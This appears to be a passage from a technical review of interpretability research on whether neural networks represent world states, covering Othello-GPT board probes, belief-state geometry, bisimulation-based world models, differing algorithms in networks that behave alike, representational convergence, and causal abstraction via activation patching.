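To test whether the network used this board, the researchers altered its activations at the latest move until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. If the altered board allowed N legal moves, they compared these with the network's N most likely moves and counted the mismatches. The network averaged 0.12 mismatches, against 2.68 when its activations were left unaltered. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. These edits extend the output check to activations that games don't produce, so they are evidence that the network causally uses the board state as well as encodes it.

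The poor linear results depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% when discs were labelled black or white. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to edit the board. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

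Behavioural equivalence helps to explain why these labels work better. If the colour of every disc and the player to move are both swapped, the same moves remain legal for the rest of the game. A machine can therefore predict legal moves without storing which colour is which, and the minimal machine doesn't store it. To recover the colours from "mine" and "yours", a probe must reverse its answer after every move, which a linear probe can't do because it only adds contributions.

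The linear encoding doesn't require a deep network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board from a one-layer transformer.

A relation between activations and board states needs the whole board, and probes get whole boards right less often than their accuracy per square suggests. If errors on different squares were independent, a probe with 99.6% accuracy per square would get all 64 squares right on 77% of boards, and one with 98.3% would do so on 33%. Errors probably cluster, so the true figures may be higher.

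### How the network updates the board

The evidence for the update check is weaker. Li, Hopkins and colleagues sorted their probe results by how long each square had been in its current state. Probes of moderate size were less accurate for squares that had just changed, or had not changed for a long time, than for squares in between.

Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could also read from the activations which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score of up to 97%. F1 combines the share of flips that the probe detects with the share of its detections that are correct. When they removed the record of one disc's flip from the activations, the network's moves more closely matched those that would be legal if that disc had not been flipped, with 0.49 errors instead of 1.69.

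The network can't track a whole game as a person would, by applying these flips to the previous board. Information in a transformer moves from lower layers to higher ones, so a board that is complete only after layer 6 can't enter layer 1 at the next move. Applying the flips move by move would take up to 60 layers, and this network has eight, so it must largely work out the board afresh from the list of moves each time.

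A bisimulation allows this, because it requires the next board to be right, however the network computes it. But the update check becomes uncertain for edited activations, because if an experimenter changed a disc and then continued the game, the network might rebuild the original board from the original moves. The board-editing experiments don't test this, because they score only the next move.

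A team that tried to reverse-engineer the network in 2024 found many local rules. One rule shifts the reading of squares B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" when a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 hold discs. This is wrong whenever B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers then correct the error. The team also counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. Individual neurons respond to small groups of these patterns, and the neurons in three layers detect 75% of the patterns almost perfectly. The team's best guess was that the network uses a large collection of such rules, though they couldn't exclude a compact algorithm alongside them.

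*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a way to search for rule-based neurons by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. According to a summary in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), neurons that test whether a move traps a line of discs are concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

The network seems to use both its representation of the board and some shortcuts to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which all 64 squares were readable and the earliest layer at which the top moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the top moves were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the full board was readable. This became more common towards the end, perhaps because simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Yet edits to the board representation still worked late in the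 game, leaving 0.11 errors on average.

Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can separate legal from illegal moves and can distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs and moving out of turn. They also measured the distance between the activations on consecutive turns. A detector based on this distance ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure rose to about 75% when they first encoded the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation pattern with a few active features.

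These results show that rule violations leave traces, but they don't complete the update check, because the rules define no next board for the reading to match after an illegal move. Cao and colleagues also leave causal tests to later work. Their measurements show that the output check holds only approximately, since the probability the network gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1% near the end.

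Even if the board can be read from a network's internal states and affects its moves, the network may not use it for other tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that models whose moves are almost all legal do not use the board as a basis for learning new tasks.

### What a probe's accuracy is worth

A powerful probe can learn to compute a variable that the network never computed. Even an untrained network preserves enough of the input for a probe to reach some accuracy. Part of the target may also be obvious from the input, so a high score needs no interesting computation. Researchers respond by limiting the probe's size, comparing its accuracy with that of a probe on a random network, or measuring how much the activations add to a simpler baseline.

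Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, combines these concerns in a single scale. The floor is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs already allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The normalised score is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg's most demanding floor for Othello predicts each square from who last played there and how long ago, without simulating flips. It gets 80% of squares right for black and white. The ceiling is 100% because the moves determine the board. The table shows the best accuracies from the three studies.

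| Probe and labels | Li, Hopkins and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Garg | Floor without flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 79.6% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 80% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.3% | 98.7% | 89.2% | 80% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | not tested | 99.6% | 98.6% | 81% |

The linear black-and-white probe does no better than the floor, which ignores flips. For "mine" and "yours", Garg's linear probe recovers 92% of the distance between floor and ceiling, so the activations do contain information about the effects of flips. Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the earlier studies did, which may explain the lower nonlinear score. A floor that guessed some flips would reduce all the normalised scores.

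Changing the rules of the game would give another control. *MetaOthello* (2026) uses variants of Othello in which the same moves lead to different boards, so a probe that picked up only the list of moves couldn't read both boards correctly.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and, instead of using probes, looked for linear maps that align one model's activations with another's. The aligned activations were highly similar, which Yuan and Søgaard take as stronger evidence for an internal board than earlier probes gave. But two networks that stored only the list of moves could also align, and alignment doesn't test whether either network updates the board correctly or uses it.

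Garg's method gives mixed results for probes of general language models. In Llama 2, an older Meta model, linear probes on the activations for place names explain 88% to 91% of the variance (R²) in the coordinates of places around the world. The spelling of the names alone explains 61%, so the activations add a lot. For places in New York City, however, spelling explains 33% and the probes only 22% to 36%. Other researchers had found that probes could predict a user's age, gender, education and social status from a conversation with 94% to 98% accuracy. A simple classifier that uses only the words gets 92% to 98%, because the conversations were written to reveal these attributes. The probes' accuracy therefore can't show whether the model represents its user.

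The ceiling matters most when part of the world is hidden. In the early coin world, for example, the floor and the ceiling for reading the coin after "a" are both at chance. In a less extreme case, Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several studies whose true effects vary by a hidden amount. When the data became noisier, the probe's R² for a quantity that depends on this variation fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information about it. The normalised score rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the network had not become worse at extracting the quantity.

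### The geometry of beliefs

For a world with hidden states, a better target is the reader's belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers represent these belief states. Their main example, a process called Mess3, has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits a token, "a", "b" or "c", which matches the new state with probability 0.85 and is each of the other two with probability 0.075.

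A reader who knows these rules starts with equal belief in all three states and applies Bayes' rule after each token.

| Text so far | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| "a" | 85.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| "aa" | 97.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| "ab" | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% |

Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about A, B or C. Each token maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle closer to one corner. Applying the three maps repeatedly, in every possible order, produces a fractal. Mess3 is therefore one of the worlds mentioned earlier that have a few hidden states but infinitely many predictive states.

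Shai and colleagues predicted this fractal from the theory and then trained a small transformer on Mess3 texts. They fitted a linear regression from the activations in its last layer to the exact beliefs, and the regression's predictions reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged during training. As controls, they checked the regression on texts not used in the fit and tried to fit it to shuffled beliefs, but the fit to shuffled beliefs failed.

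These controls show that the regression can't produce a fractal from arbitrary activations. They don't provide a floor in Garg's sense, though, and the floor for Mess3 is high. For texts of two tokens, the rules above imply that a linear function of the tokens explains more than 99% of the variance in the beliefs. The fit is less exact for longer texts, where the effect of an early token depends on the tokens after it. A network that did little more than add up its recent tokens with suitable weights would therefore come close to the right picture. Later work on how transformers compute these beliefs points to such a mechanism. According to Cao and colleagues, attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, adds a small correction for each earlier token.

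Beliefs in Mess3 are also closely tied to outputs. If P(A) is the reader's belief in state A, the probability that the next token is "a" is 0.114 + 0.659 P(A), and the same formula holds for B and C. The output of a network with perfect next-token probabilities therefore already determines the beliefs, so this world model is not emergent in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense.

Another process in the same paper avoids this problem. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but an observer must remember the first to predict the third. The network's activations distinguished beliefs that differ in this way but give the same next-bit prediction, although the regression had to use several layers together. This is better evidence that the network represents beliefs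 and not just its next prediction.

In both cases, a successful regression passes only the reading check, and only on the texts tested. As with reading the idle unit in the lamp network, this doesn't show causal use. The regression finds a direction in the activations that correlates with the belief, but later layers might compute the output from something else that varies in the same way. To test causal use, an experimenter would have to move the activations from one belief to another and check whether the predictions for the next token and later ones change as Bayes' rule requires.

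### Training a model to contain a bisimulation

One can also build the relation into a model from the start. This is common in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to collect rewards, and rewards take the place of outputs in the definition of bisimilarity. Some methods train a network so that distances between its internal states match a bisimulation metric. Teoh and colleagues used a related idea without rewards when they trained networks to predict their own next activations.

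*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) replaces single actions with skills that last several steps. Suppose an agent gets a reward if a lamp is on at the end of a step. If its actions are "press" and "wait", the right choice depends on whether the lamp is on. If its only skill is "press if the lamp is off, otherwise wait", the on and off states lead to the same reward and the same next state. A planner can then treat them as one, although carrying out the skill still depends on the lamp's state.

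Huang and colleagues define equivalence between histories, since the agent may not see the full state. Two histories are equivalent if they make the same skills available and if, for each skill, they give the same expected reward and the same discounted probability of ending in each class of equivalent histories. The discount gives less weight to skills that take longer. They prove that a planner that uses only the classes can do as well as any planner with the same skills. They also prove that combining skills into longer ones never requires a finer division into classes, and may allow a coarser one.

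To learn such classes, they train an encoder that turns each history into an abstract state. Other parts of the model must predict the reward and the next abstract state from only the current abstract state and the chosen skill. If knowing the history would not improve either prediction, histories with the same abstract state are equivalent. Both predictions are necessary. If the model predicted only the next abstract state, the encoder could make that prediction perfect by giving every history the same state, even though this would discard information needed to predict rewards.

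The theorem guarantees that any global optimum of the training objective gives a temporally abstract bisimulation, provided the model can represent the required distributions exactly. This guarantee covers only histories with positive probability in the training data. Training on a real task rarely reaches a global optimum, and a global optimum would be hard to confirm. The theorem gives no error bound for a model that is close to optimal. Meeting the two conditions also doesn't ensure that the abstract states are compact, since an encoder that kept the whole history would meet them too. Huang and colleagues encourage compactness by limiting how much information an abstract state can carry.

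In experiments with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, longer skills led to abstract states that kept the robot's position and dropped details of its body. States carrying about 56 bits predicted position with an R² of 0.98 when skills lasted 20 steps, compared with only 0.90 for states carrying about 121 bits when skills lasted 5 steps. Planning also worked better with longer skills when information was tightly limited. These results fit the theory, but planning success and probes are indirect evidence that the learned classes satisfy the definition.

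### Scoring a model with maps in both directions

*ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) uses bisimulation to score models after training. It designs experiments to discover the algorithm behind an agent's choices. The researchers tested it on two known learning algorithms that repeatedly choose between options and receive rewards. For each algorithm, they fitted small recurrent networks to its choices and judged the networks by three criteria. Behavioural similarity measures how well a network predicts choices in new experiments. Structural similarity requires the network's variables and their connections to form the same graph as the algorithm's. Dynamical similarity compares the network's internal states with the algorithm's over time.

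For this last criterion, they ran the algorithm and the fitted network through the same new experiments. They trained one neural network to predict the fitted network's states from the algorithm's, and another to do the reverse. The bisimulation score is the average error in the two directions, so lower is better. After 100 experiments designed by ATLAS, all eight runs for each algorithm had recovered the right graph. For one of the two algorithms, Q-learning, the score was as good as after 500 random experiments.

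Requiring maps in both directions is stricter than requiring bisimilarity. The press counter is bisimilar to the lamp, but it would score badly in one direction because the lamp's state doesn't determine the number of presses. The stricter requirement is useful if the aim is to recover an algorithm without unnecessary memory, but a poor score doesn't show that two systems behave differently. A good score doesn't prove that they behave alike either, because it averages errors over a sample of experiments, and the systems could still respond differently to a rare input.

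## Do networks that behave alike compute in the same way?

They often don't. Networks trained on the same task can reach the same answers by different steps, and even the order of the training data can determine which steps a network learns. Most of these networks give the same answers only on inputs like those in training, and the differences in their steps help predict where their answers will diverge.

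### Six ways to recognise a permutation

The simplest way to get networks with different mechanisms is to build them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four start by sorting the list. One of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. Another sorts in descending order, adds each number's position to it and checks that all the sums are equal. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. For example, one replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any count occurs twice.

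They compiled each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. To make each variant keep the original algorithm, they trained it to respond to interventions as that algorithm would. All 600 networks gave the right answer more than 96% of the time, though two of them could still disagree on almost 8% of lists.

Sun and Toneva's congruity score tests whether two networks share an algorithm without anyone having to say what the algorithm is. To compare networks A and B, one draws another variant of each, A′ and B′. The distance between two networks depends on how well a linear map can predict each one's activations from the other's. A comparison scores a point if A is at least as close to A′ as to B, and a second comparison scores a point if B is at least as close to B′ as to A. After n rounds with fresh variants and a total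 of s points, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If A and B share an algorithm, B should be no further from A than A′ is. Each comparison is then like a coin toss, so s is about n and the congruity is about 1. If every network is closer to its own variant, s is 2n and the congruity is 0.

Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between pairs of the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms. At 0.43, a network is closer to one with the same algorithm in about 79% of comparisons, and at 0.01 in 99.5%. The score therefore seems to reflect partial similarity, such as a shared sorting step. Nearly equal behaviour doesn't force activations to match, even up to a linear map. Because the researchers chose the algorithms, these results don't show that ordinary training would produce such differences.

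Sun and Toneva also compared two existing families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work on which attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) matter for this task had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by disrupting heads outside its circuit. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

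This fits the earlier findings, but the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could make their activations differ for reasons unrelated to the task. Two of the smaller Pythia models were also unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva could not fully explain.

Whether two networks "compute in the same way" also depends on how much detail the comparison includes. Sun and Toneva prove that if any level of description is allowed, two networks with the same outputs always share at least one description, such as "turn the input into the output". They also prove that both networks are simplifications of a larger network that runs them side by side and averages their answers. Researchers must therefore choose which intermediate steps count before they can find a difference in mechanism.

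### Tracking the lamp without updating it

Like the Othello network, most transformers have too few layers to apply one update per token. They can still track the lamp by combining tokens in parallel.

Here, 1 stands for "press" and 0 for "wait". The parity of a group of tokens is 1 if the group contains an odd number of presses and 0 otherwise. The table shows two ways to compute the parity of eight tokens, with each group's parity written under its last token.

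| Token | press | wait | press | press | wait | press | press | wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairs | | 1 | | 0 | | 1 | | 1 |
| Groups of four | | | | 1 | | | | 0 |
| All eight | | | | | | | | 1 |

The running parity takes eight updates, each of which depends on the one before. The tree in the lower rows takes four combinations, then two, then one. Combinations in the same row can happen at the same time, so the tree needs three sequential steps. For 1,024 tokens, the running parity needs 1,024 steps and the tree needs ten.

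Both methods end with 1, so the lamp is on. But the tree's intermediate values show whether a group of tokens flips the lamp, not whether the lamp is on. The last group of four has parity 0 because its two presses cancel out, although the lamp is on when the group ends. A researcher who looked for the lamp's current state in the middle layers of such a network might not find it, even if every output was right.

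*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that this idea works for every machine with finitely many states. Each token defines a function that sends every state to its successor, and composing neighbouring functions in a tree gives the effect of the whole stream. A transformer can therefore simulate T steps with a number of layers proportional to log T and a width that depends on the number of states.

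For many machines, the number of layers need not grow with T. The proof uses a theorem of Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which shows how to break a machine down into simpler ones. If those are all counters that wrap around and memories that inputs can reset, a fixed number of layers is enough. But Liu and colleagues prove that, given limits on width and precision, no fixed number of layers is enough to track the order of five objects under arbitrary shuffles, unless two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same.

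A transformer needs only one layer to track the lamp. Attention can average over all the tokens, which gives the number of presses, and the rest of the layer can compute whether that number is odd. This network resembles the press counter more than the two-state machine.

Relying on a count can cause errors. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on 19 machines with streams of 100 tokens, and the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on each machine. In the lamp task, presses and waits were equally likely, so all but about 3 in 100,000 training streams had between 30 and 70 presses. When the researchers made presses more or less common, accuracy fell, and was lowest for streams with counts that were rare in training. It also fell sharply on longer streams. A recurrent network, which updates a state token by token, made no errors on any of these tests. Neither did a transformer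 trained to output each intermediate state and to favour recent tokens.

One would expect these failures from a network that counts first and then looks up whether the count is odd, although the researchers did not fully reverse-engineer the networks. The failures show that the transformer and the recurrent network were never bisimilar, even though they behaved alike on ordinary streams.

Some transformers can't track the lamp for streams of every length, whatever they learn. In *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) prove that a transformer can't compute parity for all lengths, however many layers it has, if it has fixed numerical precision, receives no information about token positions and adds up attention from left to right. In *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, Lin and Barcelo (2025) describe a similar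 limit for transformers whose attention selects a single token at a time, even if they receive positions. Neither result contradicts the theorems on shortcuts, which allow a different network for each length.

### Two algorithms from the same training data

Liu and colleagues showed which shortcuts are possible. To find out which ones language models learn, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 shuffles. Some of the models had already been trained on ordinary text, and others started from random weights.

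Each model learned one of two algorithms. The associative algorithm combines neighbouring shuffles in a tree, as in the table above. Seven rounds are enough for 100 shuffles, because 2^7 is 128. The parity-associative algorithm first solves a version of the lamp problem. Every shuffle is equivalent to a series of swaps, and the number of swaps for a given shuffle is either always odd or always even. Odd shuffles act like "press" and even ones like "wait". Knowing the overall parity rules out half of the possible orders, which leaves three of six for three objects and 60 of 120 for five. The model then uses a tree-like procedure to identify the correct order among the rest.

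Linear probes provided one of two kinds of evidence that distinguished the algorithms. They could read the parity from early layers in the parity-associative models, but only from the last layer or not at all in the associative models. Probes for the full order became accurate at a similar, roughly exponential rate in both types, as expected of a tree-structured algorithm.

The other evidence came from running a model on two streams that differed only in the first shuffle. The researchers copied the activations for the start of one stream into the other run and checked whether the answer changed to match. In deeper layers, the copied section had to be exponentially longer to have this effect, because information about the first shuffle had already moved along the stream. With step-by-step updating, the required length would have grown by one token per layer. The researchers found no evidence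 of such updating in any model. They caution that the signs they tested for are necessary for each algorithm but don't prove that a model uses exactly that algorithm.

Models that differed only in the order of their training examples sometimes learned different algorithms. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the associative algorithm and the parity-associative one. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already been trained on text and the parity-associative one if they had not. Model size made little difference. The researchers could also choose which algorithm a model learned. Training it first to predict parity led it to the parity-associative algorithm, and training it first on artificial documents with recurring topics led it to the associative one.

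Both types were nearly perfect on streams of about the training length, but the associative models generally stayed accurate on longer streams than the parity-associative models did. The parity-associative models began to get the order wrong while still getting its parity right, as one would expect if they computed parity separately.

These models are the clearest case here of ordinary training producing different mechanisms for the same task. Both types represented the order of the objects correctly, but they differed in component structure, as described in the first section. For three objects, the parity-associative models represented the six orders as the corners of a triangular prism. One direction encoded parity, and the other two encoded which of three groups the order belonged to. The associative models had no separate direction for parity in their middle layers.

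Transformers trained on bracket sequences showed similar variation. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that one additional training run reached comparable accuracy on long-distance matches with a different circuit. In that run, the first layer's attention did the specialised work that the second layer's attention did in the main model. One run cannot show how common such differences are.

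### Clocks and pizzas

A second well-known case, from modular addition, has become less convincing. This is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59 and described two algorithms.

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. To add 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, they start with 10 at 300° and 3 at 90°. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, or 30°, the position of 1. This requires the network to multiply coordinates. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two positions, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°. Doubling that angle also gives 30°. Finding the midpoint requires only addition, and the network can do the rest with an operation similar to taking an absolute value.

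The two algorithms give different scores to a candidate answer c. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the distance from the centre to the midpoint. For 10 + 3 it is 0.26, so the right answer scores above the other answers by a smaller margin. For 10 + 4 it is 0, because the numbers are on opposite sides of the clock and their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers spaced differently.

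Zhong and colleagues found that a network with constant attention matched the Pizza formula. When they kept only one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three. They concluded that a network with ordinary, learned attention used the Clock algorithm, because its scores for right answers depended much less on the difference between a and b than the constant-attention network's did.

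Even on this account, the networks behave alike only if the interface shows just the chosen answer. If it also shows the scores, an observer could tell a Clock network from a Pizza network without looking inside them.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the account. They re-examined the two published networks, grouping neurons that respond to the same circle. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in a group's first-layer inputs, and the points formed a filled disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts, rather than the ring a Clock would produce. They found the same pattern in hundreds of newly trained networks and conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition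 in Neural Networks*, likewise find a common algorithm in both networks. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers spaced at roughly regular intervals, and combining the groups leaves one answer.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a different shape in networks that receive the two numbers side by side rather than added. These networks represent each pair of numbers as a point on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which takes four dimensions. A linear map can flatten the torus into the disc, but no linear map can recover the torus from the disc. The researchers count both as versions of one algorithm, though someone who required linear maps in both directions would count them as different. Modular addition is therefore good evidence that the number of algorithms depends on the standard of comparison. It only weakly supports the claim that training produces unrelated algorithms.

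### The same picture from different weights

In all these experiments, the networks' behaviour matched only approximately or only on some inputs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this problem by using networks whose entire behaviour fits in one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel shows everything it does.

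One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people with no fixed goal bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into a standard layered form, gave a copy random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures looked identical.

The two networks were very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output. The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the mouth or made the skull wink, and most changes left a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture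 and broke its symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several unconnected places, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect each other. They found the same contrast with two other pictures, and also when they varied many weights at once in random directions. Finding it with many weights makes it less likely that the trained network was well organised in some way that varying single weights didn't reveal.

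Bisimilarity compares the systems as they are, so a difference that appears only when someone changes the weights doesn't affect it. That difference could matter if someone trains the networks further, since training changes the weights. The experiment doesn't show that gradient descent always produces fractured networks. People had selected the evolved skull through many generations of pictures, whereas the trained network only had to copy the final picture.

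Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large language models may be fractured too. In one of their examples, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. Newer models may not make such mistakes, but the skull example shows that correct outputs wouldn't rule out a fractured interior.

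There is more direct evidence that one language model can use several mechanisms for what people regard as one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares the circuits behind 136 pairs of task variants. In some pairs, neither variant's circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant. The circuits in these pairs shared somewhat fewer of their most important connections (median overlap 0.45) than those in pairs where both circuits worked on the other variant (0.54). No pair of arithmetic variants failed in both directions, so rewording a task doesn't always make the model use a different mechanism.

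### Evidence that networks converge

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become larger and more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. Cifuentes's stability theorems, discussed earlier, would give this hypothesis some support if trained networks met the theorems' conditions.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four small language models trained from different random seeds. The researchers measured the sensitivity of parts of each model to different tokens and plotted the results as one map per model. The four maps had very similar large-scale structure, which developed in similar ways during training.

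How far larger models converge depends on how researchers measure similarity. One common measure is neighbour overlap. For each input, such as a captioned photograph, researchers list the inputs with the most similar activations in each model and count how many appear on both lists. Global measures compare the distances among all inputs at once. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) re-examined the evidence, correcting for chance similarity, which tends to be higher in larger models and when researchers report the best match among many layers. According to later papers, neighbour overlap still grew with model size after the correction, but most of the growth in several global measures disappeared. This suggested that models place the same inputs close together but differ in the overall arrangement.

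Two newer papers question that conclusion. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that the earlier comparison changed two things at once: the scale of the structure and whether exact distances counted. It finds that models also converge on global patterns of which inputs are related, and that convergence weakens as the test requires closer agreement on distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that applying the correction to the best match among layers can itself remove the growth in a global measure. They regard global convergence as an open question.

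Networks could show even strong convergence of this kind and still use different mechanisms. Suppose one network tracks the lamp with a tree and another by counting presses, and both store only "on" or "off" in their last layer. Their last layers would group all streams the same way, so their neighbour overlap would be perfect. The difference would appear only in earlier layers or on streams with unusual counts.

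No one has measured how often large models that behave alike differ in mechanism. The state-tracking experiments compared many training runs, but on an artificial task. The GPT-2 and Pythia comparison used ordinary sentences, but only of one kind, and its largest model had under three billion parameters. A useful estimate would require comparing intermediate steps on many tasks across several large models trained in the same way from different seeds.

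## What do interventions on internal states add?

Two programs can give the same output for every input and still respond differently when someone changes a value partway through the calculation. Tests on ordinary inputs can't reveal this difference because they only reach internal states that the system produces by itself. An intervention sets one internal variable to a chosen value and leaves the system's other rules unchanged. The effect shows whether and how the output depends on that variable.

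Suppose two programs read four lamp tokens, with 1 for "press" and 0 for "wait", and output 1 if the lamp ends up on. The halves program computes the parity of tokens 1 and 2 and the parity of tokens 3 and 4. The odd-even program computes the parity of tokens 1 and 3 and the parity of tokens 2 and 4. Each program then outputs 1 if its two intermediate values differ and 0 if they match, which gives the correct answer on all 16 inputs.

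An experimenter runs each program on the base input 1000 and the source input 0100, then repeats the base run but replaces its first intermediate value with the one from the source run.

| | Halves program | Odd-even program |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate values, base 1000 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Intermediate values, source 0100 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Base values after the replacement | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Output after the replacement | 1 | 0 |

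The outputs differ because the source's only press is in the first half but not in an odd position. The four tokens and two intermediate values have 64 possible combinations, and each program reaches only 16 of them without intervention. For example, the odd-even program never combines the tokens 1000 with a first intermediate value of 0 unless someone intervenes.

Replacing both intermediate values at once would reveal nothing new. Each program would output 1, as it did for the source, because its output depends only on those two values. Likewise, if an experimenter replaces a system's entire state with the state from another run, the system continues as it would have in that run. Interventions add to behavioural evidence when they change part of a state and keep the rest.

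### Causal models and causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give precise definitions of these operations. A deterministic causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that determines its value from the values of other variables. The halves program has the variables X₁ to X₄ for the tokens, U₁ and U₂ for the intermediate values and Y for the output. Its mechanisms are

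U₁ = X₁ ⊕ X₂, U₂ = X₃ ⊕ X₄ and Y = U₁ ⊕ U₂,

where ⊕ gives 1 if its two arguments differ and 0 if they match. The odd-even program has V₁ = X₁ ⊕ X₃, V₂ = X₂ ⊕ X₄ and Y = V₁ ⊕ V₂. A neural network processing one input is also a causal model, whose variables are its inputs, activations and outputs.

A hard intervention replaces the mechanisms of one or more variables with constants. For example, setting U₁ to 0 removes its dependence on X₁ and X₂ but leaves the formulas for U₂ and Y unchanged. Giving a system an ordinary input also counts as an intervention, on the input variables.

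An interchange intervention, often called activation patching, sets a variable to the value it takes on a different input, as in the experiment above. It is convenient for neural networks because the experimenter can copy activations from a run in which the parity is odd, without knowing in advance which activations stand for "odd".

To decide whether a network L carries out an algorithm H, one needs a function τ that translates the values of L's variables into values of H's variables, and a function ω that translates interventions on L into interventions on H. Write Solve(L_i) for the values that all of L's variables take under intervention i. The translation is exact if

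τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

In the most common kind of causal abstraction, an alignment map determines both functions. The map assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of network variables and a rule for translating the group's values. It can leave some network variables unassigned.

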